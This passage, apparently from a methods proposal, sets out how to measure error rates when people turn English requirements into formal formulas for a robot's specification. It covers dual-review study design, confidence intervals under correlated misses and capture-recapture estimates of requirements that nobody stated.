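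Every formula would then go to two reviewers. One would read the finished formula. The other would write a new one from the English sentence without seeing the first, and a program would compare the two. Some reviewers should have taken the same course as the writer and some a different one. If 15% of the 800 formulas are wrong, the reviewers will have 120 errors to find. A miss rate of 50% would have an interval of roughly 41% to 59%, or somewhat wider if the same reviewers keep missing the same things. That is narrow enough to distinguish high dependence from moderate and would replace the most influential assumption in BAHAMAS with a measurement.

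With a ρ of 0.2, the 800 formulas provide about as much information as 286 independent ones, so an overall HEP of 0.15 would have an interval of about 0.11 to 0.19. The rates of rare slips would remain uncertain because, at THERP's rate of 0.003, the study would produce only two or three slips, too few to tell whether that rate is right.

People may also behave differently when they know someone is counting their errors. There is no basis here for a correction like the AIR Data Store's multiplier of 0.008. It would be better to sample formulas that the same companies had already put into use, have the companies label traces for them, and compare the error rates.

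The biggest gap in the HEP is that it leaves out errors that come from wishes nobody thought to state, and these may be the most damaging errors. If the company never considers that a delivery could take a year, the set of traces will not include such a delay, and a formula without a deadline will count as correct.

Researchers could estimate part of what is missing by having two groups list the company's requirements separately. Suppose one group lists 20 and the other 18, with 15 in common. If the groups worked independently, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, which is one more than the 23 they found between them. But a requirement so obvious that everyone takes it for granted will be on neither list, and the estimate will be too low. The researchers could also show the company several months of the trained robot's simulated behaviour and count the complaints that match no stated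 requirement. This count would be a minimum, because the company can only object to things that go wrong in the simulation.
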